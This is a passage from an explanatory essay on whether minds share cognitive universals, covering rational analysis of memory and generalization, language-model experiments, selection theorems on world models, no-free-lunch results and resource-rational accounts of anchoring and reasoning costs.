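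The method also explained a result that Anderson had earlier attributed to the mind's wiring. People take longer to recognize a sentence such as "The lawyer is in the park" if they have learned many other facts about the lawyer. Anderson had proposed that a concept has a fixed amount of activation to share among its facts. On the rational analysis, the word "lawyer" is a worse clue when it could point to ten facts than when it could point to two. He had run an experiment that separated these explanations by testing some facts about a concept more often than others. Recognition time depended on how likely a fact was to come up, not on how many facts there were.

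Anderson treated the assumption that behavior is optimal as a hypothesis to be judged by its predictions. He did not justify it by appealing to evolution, because evolution does not optimize in many cases. His method can therefore be applied to a mind of any origin.

### Forgetting and the news

The best-known test of this analysis compares forgetting with the news. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he learned them again after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), fitted his results with the equation

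savings = 47.56 × *T*^(−0.126)

where savings is a percentage and *T* is the delay in hours. This gives about 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Many psychologists had expected forgetting to work like radioactive decay, with memory losing the same fraction of what is left in every period. If Ebbinghaus had gone on losing a third of his savings every day, he would have had practically none after a month. Real forgetting is fast at first and then very slow, and a power function, in which time is raised to a fixed exponent, describes it well. Practice follows a similar curve. When Ebbinghaus relearned lists on successive days, the number of trials he needed fell quickly and then more slowly, and a power function accounted for 99.6% of the variation, against 94.9% for an exponential one. Six days of practice are too few to separate the two curves clearly, but Anderson and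 Schooler note that power functions usually win over longer periods too.

They then looked for the same curves outside the head, in three records of what people have to remember:

- Words in *New York Times* headlines. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" has to recall who that is in order to decide whether to read on.
- Words that adults said to children, from a collection of recorded conversations. Each word requires the child to recall its meaning.
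- The senders of Anderson's e-mail from March 1985 to December 1989. A message from someone requires Anderson to recall who they are.

For the headlines, they counted the days a word had appeared in the previous 100 and calculated how likely it was to appear the next day. In all three records, an item's chance of recurring depended on how often and how recently it had appeared, and these relationships had the same form as those in human memory. The odds that a word would recur fell roughly as a power function of the time since it last appeared.

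The analysis also explains why a power function for need should produce one for speed. Most memories have almost no chance of being needed at a given moment, and a few have a high one. Anderson and Schooler assume a common distribution for such cases, in which the number of memories with odds greater than *q* is proportional to 1/*q*. If the mind considers memories in descending order of their odds, a memory with half the odds has twice as many ahead of it and takes twice as long to reach. So when the odds fall as a power function, retrieval time rises as one.

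A third pattern had been harder for theories of memory to explain. People remember an item better on a test that comes soon if they studied it twice in quick succession, but better on a much later test if the two study sessions were far apart. Names in the news follow a similar pattern. A name that appears on Monday and Tuesday may belong to a passing story, whereas one that appears in both March and June will probably appear again.

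The early records were too small for exact predictions. In *The environmental basis of memory*, Anderson, Betts and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with posts from popular Twitter accounts and comments on popular Reddit forums. The two sources had very similar statistics, which agreed with the earlier studies. But none of the existing mathematical models of memory the researchers tried predicted these statistics well. A new model, based on Anderson's original account of the environment, did better on both the online data and a wide range of memory experiments. It relied on a variable the researchers had found in the posts, which was how long an item keeps appearing.

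This is strong evidence that memory and its environment match, but weaker evidence about which one shaped the other, because people wrote every headline, e-mail and tweet. Editors drop a story when readers have lost interest, and friends write to people they still remember. If human memory faded differently, topics might drop out of the news differently too. Godfrey-Smith came to emphasize this kind of feedback. A record that people did not produce, such as how often a bird meets the same predator or fruit, would better test whether the world itself has this pattern.

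### A law of generalization

Anderson and Schooler took their title from the psychologist Roger Shepard's description of perception as a reflection of the world. In 1987 Shepard had published the boldest universal law of this kind, which describes how minds extend what they learn to new cases.

Suppose that a bird eats a berry and falls ill. It should avoid similar berries, but how similar? Some range of colors goes with the poison, and the bird knows only that this berry was inside it. If the range has width *s*, and the berry was equally likely to lie anywhere within it, the chance that a second berry at distance *x* is also poisonous is 1 − *x*/*s*, or zero if *x* is larger than *s*. The bird does not know *s*, so it has to average over the possibilities. If widths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the results are

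| Distance from the first berry | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each width alone gives a straight line down to zero. The average falls steeply and then flattens, because with growing distance only the wider ranges still count, and their lines are less steep. For a continuous spread of widths with density *p*(*s*), the chance at distance *x* is

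*g*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*s*)(1 − *x*/*s*) d*s*, taken over all *s* greater than *x*

and its slope is minus the integral of *p*(*s*)/*s* over the same widths. As *x* grows, fewer widths remain in the integral, so the curve can never get steeper, whatever the bird believes about *s*. If *p*(*s*) = *a*²*s*e^(−*as*), which makes very narrow and very wide ranges both unlikely, the integrand becomes *a*²(*s* − *x*)e^(−*as*), and the answer is exactly

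*g*(*x*) = e^(−*ax*)

Generalization then falls by the same proportion with every unit of distance. Shepard showed that other reasonable beliefs about *s* give curves close to this one.

The distance in the law is psychological, so equal steps in wavelength need not look like equal steps in color. Shepard placed colors, shapes and sounds on a map so that the chance of responding to one as if it were another depended only on the distance between them. The procedure required that chance to fall with distance but did not specify the shape of the curve. The curve was close to exponential for both people and pigeons.

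Shepard's derivation of the law assumes a world in which similar things tend to have similar consequences, and a learner that does not know how far the similarity extends. Because it does not refer to evolution, a trained machine in such a world should generalize in the same way. An alien should not if similar things in its world do not tend to have similar consequences. Shepard himself, though, suggested that the law might hold for all sentient organisms because evolution would have built the same principles into them. Godfrey-Smith, in the interview with Marshall, calls him a "Darwinian rationalist", someone who thinks that evolution has fitted our minds to the world so well that pure reasoning can achieve a surprising amount in science.

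Later tests have mostly supported the law. Ken Cheng reported in 2000 that honeybees trained to find food at one place generalized to nearby places along a roughly exponential curve. Raja Marjieh and colleagues found support in 2024 in hundreds of thousands of human judgments about natural images, which vary in many more ways than the simple stimuli of earlier experiments. The main exception is stimuli that people have trouble telling apart, for which a bell-shaped curve often fits better. The law's success also has a rival explanation, because Chris Sims derived a similar curve in 2018 from the limited capacity of perception. An exponential curve in a new species would therefore not show whether it came from the world or from limits on processing information.

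### Machines with known training problems

Researchers have to guess which problems shaped an animal's mind, but they know what problem a neural network was trained to solve. *Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, was an early study that used this advantage. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, McCoy's team started from the fact that language models first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. A system trained to do this should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant.

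A system that treats counting as predicting text should be more accurate when the answer is a common number. If its count leaves 29 and 30 equally plausible, and 30 is four times as common in text, its best guess is 30, with a probability of 80%. GPT-4, a model from 2023, showed this pattern. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It also decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Newer models count far better, but these results are still a good example of behavior predicted from the task alone.

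A more exact study concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on three families of problems. In the simplest, the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. Training uses a fixed number of urns, each with its own mix of colors.

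A network can either memorize the training urns and identify which one the balls come from, or learn a general rule that works for any urn. With eight colors and every mix equally likely in advance, the best general rule is to add one to the count of each color before computing its share. After 10 draws with 4 red balls, the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%. Memorizing almost always gives a lower error on the training urns. If the task alone determined the strategy, every network that could memorize those urns would do so.

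The networks often learned the general rule first and switched to memorizing later. With a large variety of urns, they kept the general rule for much longer. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by adding a cost for complexity. In simplified form, the preference for memorizing after *N* steps of training is

*k* × *N*^(1−*α*) × (error saved by memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

where *k* and *α* describe how fast the network learns. Early in training the complexity term dominates and favors the simple rule. As evidence accumulates, the saving in error takes over. More urns make memorizing more complex, and the delay before the switch then grows faster than the complexity does. If *α* were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed.

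To apply the formula, the researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy would need, and fitted three numbers to the network's behavior without looking at its weights. Across 72 combinations of settings and network sizes, the formula's predictions had an average *R*² of 0.97 for a regression task, agreed with the network 92% of the time in a classification task, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's predictions for the urns. The formula also correctly predicted that the time to the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. But it covers tasks in which only two strategies matter, and the researchers tested it on the kinds of sequence the network had seen in training. The results also do not support a pure form of the problem view. Removing either the learning rate or the complexity penalty made the formula fail, and wider networks,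 which seem to penalize complexity less, memorized more.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues applied the idea to people. They asked Claude 2, an older language model, to invent about 10,000 realistic classification problems, such as telling healthy from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. They trained a network to learn each new problem from examples and then tested it on classic psychology experiments. They call the approach ecologically rational analysis because it replaces the researcher's own model of the environment with a large sample of everyday problems.

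One of the experiments, which Shepard and colleagues designed in 1961, has six types of category. In the easiest type, a single feature such as color determines the category, while in the hardest, people have to memorize each object. Average human error rises from 2% on the easiest type to 20% on the hardest, and the order of difficulty was the same for the network. A second network, trained in a similar way on problems from a formula the researchers wrote by hand, matched people much less well, with a squared error of 0.26 against 0.03. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because the networks differed mainly in the problems they had learned from.

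The network's advantage over other theories was smaller. In a replication of the six-type experiment, it best fit an estimated 43% of participants, while Anderson's older rational model of categories best fit 41%. In a different test, the network differed from people on one of seven new objects. The approach also matched people in another area, learning how two quantities are related. About 75% of the relationships Claude invented were straight lines, and most of those rose. Like people, the network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones. In all, Jagadish and colleagues compared the approach with human behavior in 15 experiments.

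The weak point is the source of the problems. Claude generated them, and it learned from human writing, which records the problems people notice and the way they simplify them. Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated problems with real datasets and found similar statistics, but they acknowledge that the problems may already reflect human limits. A network trained on them could then resemble people partly because it learned from human simplifications of the world.

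### Explanations after the fact

Critics have long complained that rational analysis is too flexible. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most rational analysis models lack hard evidence that they describe real human environments, and critics call them "just-so" stories in which the theorist invents an environment to fit the data. Simon was one of these critics, even though his own example of the ant traced complex behavior to the environment. The risk is clear in Anderson's sixth step, which lets a researcher keep revising the goal and the environment. Eventually the researcher will find some problem to which the observed behavior is the best solution.

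One defense is to measure the environment separately, as Anderson and Schooler did with headlines. Another is to predict something new. OECS gives the example of a 1997 analysis in which Schooler and Anderson predicted how context and recency would combine to help people complete words. Machines allow a stronger test than either, because researchers can change the training problem and see whether the behavior changes too. The urn experiments did this by varying the number of urns. Researchers cannot make a comparable change to the world a child grows up in, such as altering how often headlines recur.

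Even when the fit is good, the best solution to a problem does not show how a system reached it. Human forgetting could match the environment because selection tuned it over many generations, or because each brain adjusts to what it encounters in childhood. This is partly an advantage in explaining the origin of cognitive universals, because if selection, learning and gradient descent all reach the same solution, the trait belongs to the problem, and a new mind with the same problem should have it too. But each process has to reach that solution, and the urn experiments show that a network can spend much of its training with a strategy that is not the best one for its training data.

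Rational analysis also takes the goal as given in its first step. It can work out how cautious a walking robot should be if falling reduces its reward, but it cannot explain why falling should matter to the robot. This limits how well the problem view can explain motives, except those that serve some other goal. And rational analysis predicts behavior without establishing what produces it. Simon's robot and his ant might take the same path home using very different machinery, unless someone can prove that finding the way requires a particular internal structure, such as a map.

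## Proofs that capable agents must share some internal structure

Selection theorems are proofs that any agent performing well enough on a set of tasks must have a certain internal structure. For example, an ant that only walks home can manage with a few rules about slopes and pebbles, but researchers have now proved that an agent flexible enough to reach any spot on the beach on request must contain information equivalent to a map.

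The name "selection theorems" comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021). "Selection" here means selection for performance by any process. Wentworth's examples are natural selection, the training of machine-learning systems and economic profit, and *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others. A selection theorem need not involve a selection process. If it shows that performing well requires a trait, then anything that performs well has that trait, whether or not it evolved.

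A commenter on Wentworth's post compares these theorems to a well-known limit on sorting. A program that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items must distinguish every possible order. Five items have 120 possible orders, and six comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish at most 64. Every such program, including any not yet written, therefore needs at least seven comparisons for some lists of five.

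### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt at such a proof concerned regulators, which keep something steady, as a cow's brain does its blood temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that a brain must build models of its environment insofar as it keeps its owner alive. In their setup, the state of a system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

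The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state of the system, sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If it instead always chose whichever of the two is more common overall, outcomes would become more uniform, so it is not the best regulator. The best one therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call that a model.

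This is a very weak sense of "model". If a lamp has to keep a stairwell lit at all hours, the best policy is to leave it on. "On by day, on by night" is a function of the time of day, so the lamp counts as a model of day and night. Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that only copied its input would qualify. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Imran Thobani makes a similar complaint about a related theorem in control theory and argues that a real model has to make predictions the agent can use.

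Wentworth's repair adds a delay between when the regulator stores a summary of its data and when it learns which of many games it is playing. For example, a trader might see the morning sky and know that someone may offer a bet on rain that afternoon, at any price. If a ticket that pays $1 costs 35 cents, the trader should buy it when the chance of rain is 40% but not when it is 30%, so the trader's notes have to distinguish skies that mean 30% from skies that mean 40%. Two skies that both mean 30% never require different decisions, so the shortest possible notes record them in the same way and contain only the probability of rain.

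This version proves that an agent must have a real model, but only if the agent makes the best possible decisions, faces a wide enough variety of later problems and is penalized for storing information. The last condition is a limit on the agent, so the result does not follow from the task alone.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

More recent theorems do not require the agent to be optimal. They use regret, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one.

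Suppose that 30% of people have an infection, which gives 90% of them a fever, and that 10% of everyone else has a fever too. Someone with a fever then has the infection with a probability of 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. If everybody sits in a sauna hot enough to raise their temperature, a fever is no longer evidence of infection, and the right estimate is 30%. But if fevers caused the infection and the ordinary statistics were the same, the right estimate in the sauna would be 79%. Data from ordinary days would be the same in both cases, so a doctor who diagnoses well both on ordinary days and in the sauna must in effect know whether the infection causes fevers or fevers cause the infection.

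*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general form of this. If an agent's regret stays low under each of a large set of changes to its environment, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which records what affects what and how strongly. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. The proof works by varying the mixture of changes and finding the points where the agent's decision flips, because these points reveal the underlying probabilities.

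The result holds even if the agent sees only some of the variables, but the agent must know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the environment, as in diagnosis or forecasting. The result also does not cover a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely the outcomes spread but never their average. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory.

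*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The robot has ten pushes and must choose between two goals, opening the door at most *r* times or opening it more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to one of them. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a capable robot will choose "more" when *r* is 6 and "at most" when *r* is 7. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 70% from the robot's choices alone.

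The theorem covers agents that see the whole state of a finite environment and do not choose at random. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the estimate differs from it by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

When *P* is 0.5 and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and at most 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best rate on the longer goals must have *P* right to within about 0.022.

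Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. If one kind of push opens a door 70% of the time and another 40%, a robot trying to open the door immediately only has to know which push works more often. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such agents put no useful bound on the probabilities of each action's outcomes. This is why the lamp in the stairwell does not need a model.

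The researchers also tested their method on agents that broke its main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The models extracted from them still had a low average error, which shrank as the goals got longer, at about the same rate as the theorem's bound.

It is harder to infer a world model from an agent's choices when the agent sometimes acts at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) showed that the result still holds for such agents if *δ* is below 1/2, and extended it to environments that the agent only partly observes. The limit of 1/2 makes sense, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the robot's two goals, then pursues the one it picks, gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing which goal is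 likelier.

All these proofs establish that the information is somewhere in the agent's policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions. A giant table of correct answers would also meet the proofs' conditions. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan.

### Bets, regret and memory

Few real agents do well at every goal. The theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assume only low average regret, and they allow random choices and hidden parts of the environment. The main idea is to treat each prediction as a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions.

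Let *m* be the distance between the event's true probability and one half. The better side of the bet wins with probability 1/2 + *m* and the worse side with probability 1/2 − *m*. An agent that picks the worse side with probability *w* therefore loses 2*mw* of its possible winnings. As a share of the best possible result, its regret is

regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

If the event has a 75% chance, *m* is 0.25 and the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 then bets wrongly at most 7.5% of the time. If the event has a 51% chance, *m* is 0.01 and the fraction is about 0.039. That is the regret of an agent that always bets wrongly, so a limit of 0.05 doesn't restrict how the agent bets. Under that limit, the agent can treat all chances between about 48.7% and 51.3% as the same.

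The formula also works for averages. If an agent's average regret is 0.05 and half of its bets have an *m* of at least 0.25, it bets wrongly at most 15% of the time on that half.

Nayebi uses this to prove that some agents need memory. Suppose that a robot passes a light on its left or its right and then reaches a junction that always looks the same. Food has a 75% chance of being on the left if the light was on the left, and a 25% chance if the light was on the right. A robot that has forgotten the light must bet on "left" equally often in both cases. If it bets on "left" 80% of the time, it picks the less likely side 20% of the time in one case and 80% in the other. These two rates always add up to 100%, and picking the less likely side carries a regret of two thirds, so the robot's average regret is one third however it bets. A robot with a lower regret must remember something about the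 light. Memory is on nearly every list of cognitive universals, and Nayebi derives the need for it without any premise about evolution.

An agent can make bets of this kind correctly without knowing exact probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most five percentage points.

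The argument about memory also applies to lasting conditions. If a rustle in the grass usually means a predator in one season but nothing in another, an agent with low regret must keep some internal record of which season it is in. Nayebi compares the function of such records to that of emotions, without making any claim about feelings. The record resembles one part of fear, the lasting alertness that changes how an animal interprets ambiguous signs.

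| Theorem | When regret must be low | What the agent sees | Random choices | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Under every change in a large set | Some or all variables | No | A causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | On every goal up to a certain length | Everything | No | The probable results of each action |
| Cifuentes | On every goal in a set | Everything or only part | Yes | The probable results of each action |
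| Nayebi | On average over a set of bets | Everything or only part | Yes | The predictions and memories that the bets require |

### When two agents must draw the same distinctions

One of Nayebi's corollaries concerns two agents that take the same tests. Suppose eight different histories could lead up to a bet, and they fall into three groups, each calling for a different set of confident bets. An agent whose regret approaches zero has to distinguish the three groups. If it also draws no distinctions that the bets don't require, it has exactly three memory states. A second agent that meets the same conditions also has three, and each matches a different one of the first agent's states. This holds even if natural selection produced one agent and gradient descent the other.

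The corollary requires that, for any two histories in different groups, at least one test has a confident "yes" for one history and a confident "no" for the other. It also makes a much bigger assumption, that the agents are minimal. A brain or a large network can store plenty of detail that no test requires, and two agents that both do well could differ in all of it. Even between minimal agents, the dictionary does not preserve similarity, so states that are close together in one agent may be far apart in the other. Contravariance theorems address the related question of whether harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions.

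The tests also limit what any agent must represent. A program that labels photographs could have almost no regret without any information about its own hardware, because none of its tasks depend on that information.

### Worlds without structure

The no-free-lunch theorems describe what happens when the environment has no structure to learn. David Wolpert published versions for learning from examples in the 1990s. In 1997, he and William Macready proved one for optimization, which implies that no search method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems (*The frame problem in quantitative practice*, 2026).

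*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves the point for learning by counting possible worlds. Suppose there are four kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, which gives 16 possible worlds. A learner finds out about three kinds and must predict the fourth. Whatever it has seen, two worlds remain, and the fourth mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other. A learner that expects patterns to continue is therefore right in half of the worlds, and so is one that expects them to break. The score covers only the unseen mushroom because including examples the learner has already seen would reward it for merely reproducing them, as Wolpert notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

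The weak point is averaging over all 16 worlds as if they were equally likely. That amounts to tossing a coin for each mushroom, and nobody could learn anything in such a world. For this reason, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) questions Wolpert's claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent, and defends the narrower claim that no algorithm relying on data alone works everywhere. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that the original theorem stops applying once we know that some possibilities are much more likely than others.

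Nayebi's formula gives the same result for a world of coin tosses, where every unseen mushroom has a 50% chance of being poisonous. In that world, *m* and the regret are both zero whatever the agent bets, so good performance doesn't require the agent to have any particular structure. Minds can have cognitive universals of this kind only if their environments have patterns that matter to their tasks.

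When an environment has patterns, some biases do better than others, but none does well in every environment. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites a version of the theorem in which every learner will probably do badly in some environment. It also treats a preference for simple solutions as a "substantive assumption" about which models are good. Shepard's law of generalization rests on the same kind of assumption.

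### Competence and motives

Selection theorems assume an agent that already performs well and do not show that any process will produce one. Training can be slow to reach the best strategy, as in the urn experiments. Natural selection can stop short of a good solution, or never start toward one if the first steps reduce fitness.

This weakens a suggestion that Richens and colleagues make about evolution. Biologists have traced abilities such as planning and imagination to special pressures, including uncertain food supplies and complicated social lives. Richens and colleagues think their theorem could make these explanations unnecessary. An animal that had to solve simple navigation problems at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would already need a world model. But the theorem does not explain why some lineages learned to solve such problems at the first attempt and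 others did without this skill, and uncertain food or complicated social lives could still be the reason.

The theorems also constrain what an agent knows much more than what it wants. In most of these proofs, the agent receives a goal from outside and has to do well at whichever one it gets. A robot that knows how often a push opens the door can use this to open the door or to keep it shut. To achieve low regret in a betting task, a robot may have to predict whether a fall will break it, but it wins just as much for correctly predicting that it will break as that it won't. Researchers have proved separate theorems about whether agents with many different goals would seek power.

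## The case for the learner's limits

The trader in the previous section kept the shortest possible notes on the morning sky, recording only the chance of rain, because storing anything else would have used more resources. Storing information uses resources in every physical mind. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that aliens would think in familiar ways because they too would have limited space, time and materials.

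### Minsky's argument from economy

Fifty features, each present or absent, can combine into about a quadrillion (2^50) different scenes. A mind that stored whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognize a tree in a new place and use the same mental machinery on each object in turn. Minsky thought that ideas of cause and goal save effort in similar ways, and he expected intelligent aliens to have memory, planning and subgoals. He also expected them to be self-aware, so that they could look after their own welfare. His argument about saving effort explains why a mind might have an idea of itself, but not why it would care what happens to itself.

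Minsky's second argument is about how minds find ideas. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest possible computer programs one by one. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all did a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that any search that starts with simple processes will find arithmetic long before any rival. Slightly altered versions of arithmetic don't work. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would be zero and 4 + 5 would be 3, so the system would be useless for keeping track of real things.

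Narens, by contrast, doubted that aliens need the natural numbers, since a civilization could do its engineering without defining them. Minsky and Narens could both be right, because an idea can be easy to find without being necessary. Minsky's search went through programs in order of size, while natural selection and gradient descent modify what already exists. Both processes may still favor simple solutions, as the networks in the urn experiments did early in training. Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is concerned with survival and control of the physical world.

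### Counting the cost of thought

Anderson's rational analysis assumed as little as possible about the cost of computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put that cost at the center. A mind should use the strategy *h* that maximizes

expected utility of the result of *h* − expected cost of running *h*

The cost is the value of what else the mind could have done with the time and mental resources that *h* uses. The choice is only among strategies that the mind can run. A person can count and recall facts, for example, but cannot apply Bayes' theorem as a single mental step.

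The best-known application is to anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a number already in mind. Psychologists long saw this as irrational. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* explains it as a compromise between speed and accuracy. In this model, people start from the anchor and adjust it repeatedly, and given enough time they would reach the best estimate their knowledge allows. The adjustments are partly random, but a simpler version without randomness is enough to show why people stop early.

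Suppose someone has to guess how many beans are in a jar, and everything they know about jars and beans suggests 500. They start from 100, a number in a question they were just asked. Each adjustment halves the distance to 500 and takes 4 points of effort, and the final answer loses 1 point for every 10 beans of error.

| Adjustments | Estimate | Cost of error | Cost of effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
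| 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 400 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 450 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 475 | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 |

The best policy is to stop after three adjustments and answer 450. If the number in the question had been 900, the same policy would give 550. Two people with the same knowledge would differ by 100 beans because of an uninformative number. If each adjustment lost them 8 points, they should stop after two and answer 400 and 600 respectively. If the penalty for errors doubled and each adjustment still lost them 4 points, they should make four adjustments and answer 475 and 525. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both tendencies in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they had thought of the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it.

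Nobody could work out the table before answering, because calculating it requires the number they are trying to find, 500. Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning solve the problem in the formula and leave people with simple habits that usually work. A habit of making about three adjustments could serve someone well over many guesses.

Other animals have similar habits. If one bush has berries 70% of the time and another has them 30% of the time, always choosing the first succeeds 70% of the time. People and other animals often choose the first only about 70% of the time, which lowers their success rate to 58%. An animal would behave this way if it imagined one possible outcome for each decision and acted on it. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, which found that imagining a single outcome is the best policy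 when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, because the time saved allows more decisions. Imagining more outcomes is worthwhile when more is at stake, and people do move toward always choosing the better option when experimenters offer more money.

### Three human limits, and whether machines share them

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Thomas Griffiths (2020) traces much of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. He thinks these limits apply to other animals too, but that machines can often avoid them.

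Limited time explains why people learn quickly. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn, and even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. People therefore need strong inductive biases that point them toward the right conclusions. Language models have far more data. GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person speaking continuously at 150 words a minute would take about 5,000 years to say that much, and would say only 9 billion words in a million hours. Since engineers can usually collect more data, they have less reason to build good biases into a machine. But some machines still have to learn from little data, such as a program that must adapt to a new user before the user stops using it.

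Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer, but finding those moves takes a lot of computation or a huge table of stored solutions. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using subgoals such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths concludes that subgoals result from limited computation, and that a machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. Go experts have found some computer play alien because they could not see what goal a move served. Minsky, however, expected every intelligent mind to use subgoals. He is right that every physical machine has some limit, but the limit affects how a machine thinks only on problems large enough to reach it.

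Current AI systems do reach it. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, take more time and money the longer they think. In tests reported in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning typically accounted for about 95% of the cost of the text a model generated. As with anchoring, saving on this cost can make a machine depend more on irrelevant details. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how models respond to changes in how a choice is presented, such as a preselected option. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to these nudges, but for GPT-5, even a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum, and a medium level cost more than 100 times as much.

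Limited communication explains culture, because people cannot copy what they know from one brain to another and so rely on language, teaching, writing and institutions. Griffiths compares the result to an algorithm that divides a calculation among many processors. Suppose that half of a village blames an illness on the well and half blames the food, and that new cases are three times as likely if the well is to blame. If the next generation adopts each belief in proportion to how well it explained the cases, 75% will blame the well, which is also the probability that a single ideal reasoner who began undecided would give to that explanation. The split of beliefs across the village represents this probability, even though each villager holds only one belief.

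Machines share, in part, the limit that one learner cannot directly copy what another knows. Engineers can copy a trained network's weights exactly, so thousands of machines can use what one learned, which removes much of the need for teaching. But copying weights does not work between networks with different designs, and a copy that discovers something during a task usually has to report it to the others in words.

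Most machines do not face all three limits at once, because engineers can give them more data, power and bandwidth. Griffiths suggests that a space probe would be an exception, because it would have to learn and act by itself with little power and a slow connection to Earth. If he is right, the probe should think more like a person than a program in a data center does, even if engineers trained both the same way.

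### Do people and machines find the same problems costly?

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compared people's response times with the number of tokens that models generated while reasoning. The study counted tokens instead of timing the models because speed depends heavily on the computer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the study used seven types of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles that required finding a rule behind pairs of colored grids took the most. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation with human response times averaged 0.57 within a problem type and was 0.97 across types, where 1 is a perfect match. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only seven points.

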